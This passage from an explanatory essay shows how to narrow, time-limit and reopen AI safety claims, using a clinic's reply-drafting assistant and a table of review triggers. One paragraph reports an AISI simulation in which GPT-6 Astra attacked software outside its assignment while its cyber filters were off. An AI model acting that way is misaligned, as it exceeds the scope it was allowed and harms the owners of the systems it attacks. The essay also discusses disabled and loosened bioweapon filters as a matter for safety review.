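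He also points out that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. He thinks this gap would have been fine a year earlier but now seems long. A clinic that keeps the same version of its assistant may reasonably let a safety claim stand for a year, but a developer's claim about a model that changes every few weeks needs to expire much sooner.

### Rewriting three common claims

"Our assistant is safe" becomes something like this:

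> Version 4.2 of our assistant drafts replies about appointments, repeat prescriptions and reviewed test results for adult patients. In a six-month trial at one clinic, where trained staff approved every reply, an estimated 1.5 seriously wrong replies a month reached patients, below the clinic's limit of three. The trial did not cover advice about symptoms. The clinic's safety officer accepted this use for 12 months, or until the assistant or the way staff use it changes.

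The claim no longer includes the word "safe" and is more useful without it. It is too long for an advertisement, but the supplier could write "for drafting replies that your staff check" and print the full version below. The supplier would have to present the figures as one clinic's results, because busier staff elsewhere might miss more errors.

"AI is safe" cannot be rewritten in this form because AI has no version to name and no fixed list of purposes, users or safeguards, so most of the table would stay blank. People who say it often mean something narrower. A hospital director might mean that each of the 14 AI products her staff use has passed the hospital's review. That is a different claim, and she can defend it, but she would have to say what the review covered.

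"AI is dangerous" is easier to reword than "AI is safe" because, in its weaker sense, it is true if even one use is intolerable. For example, a critic could cite AISI's simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its assignment while its cyber filters were off. To claim an intolerable risk, the critic would also have to say who can use the model without those filters and what harm would follow. Like claims of safety, claims of danger should expire, because the developer may fix the fault.

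The claim that AI could kill everyone is a forecast about the whole technology, so most of the form does not apply. In the post Davis quotes, Hubinger personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. This is more precise than "AI is dangerous" because it specifies an event, a probability and a period. Readers would still need to know his reasons and what evidence would lower his estimate.

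### When to reopen a claim

Anyone who makes a safety claim should state in advance what would lead them to review it. Otherwise, the decision whether to review it falls to people who may have a product to sell or may not want to repeat a six-month trial.

| Event | What may have changed | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | How often the model makes mistakes, and which ones | The same tests on the old and new versions, and a new check of how many errors staff catch |
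| New tools or access | What the system can do, including by accident | A list of everything the new permissions allow, and attempts to get past the limits |
| New users | How well people notice mistakes, and how badly a mistake hurts them | A trial with those users, with separate results for vulnerable groups |
| Incident | Confidence in the error rate or in a safeguard | The cause, a search of the logs for similar cases, and a comparison with the expected number |
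| Removed or weakened safeguard | A condition that the claim relied on | New tests without it, and a review of what happened while it was off |
| New limit or definition | What counts as passing | The old results judged against both wordings |

An incident does not necessarily refute the claim. If the clinic's average really is 1.5 bad replies a month, it will have four or more in about one month out of 15 by chance alone. Six or more would happen less than once in 200 months, so a month like that is a good reason to suspend the assistant while someone investigates. A single reply sent without anyone's approval would be more serious than either, even if the patient came to no harm, because it would disprove the clinic's claim that a person approves every reply.

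A missing safeguard can affect many conversations before anyone acts, as the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* suggests. A safety claim that assumed the filters were on would not have covered those chats. Switching the filters back on would protect later chats, but finding out whether anyone had already obtained dangerous help would require searching the earlier ones.

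The Next Web also reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model in 2026. There can be good reasons to do this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that strict filters also block harmless requests. After loosening a filter, a developer should therefore count both the dangerous requests that now get through and the harmless ones still blocked.

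A change of definition is easy to miss because the product stays the same. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, but the company rewrote it to focus on whether AI could replace scarce experts. Anthropic's report says that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may reflect the danger better, but "below the threshold" is now a weaker assurance, so a buyer comparing this year's claim with last year's needs both wordings.

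While a claim is under review, the clinic can go back to the previous version or have staff write the replies themselves. If the new evidence doesn't support the full claim, the clinic may be able to keep a narrower one, such as a claim about appointments only. Otherwise it has to withdraw the claim and tell everyone who relied on it. The supplier may have copied the clinic's figures into brochures and bids for other contracts, so both the clinic and the supplier should keep a list of where the claim has been used.
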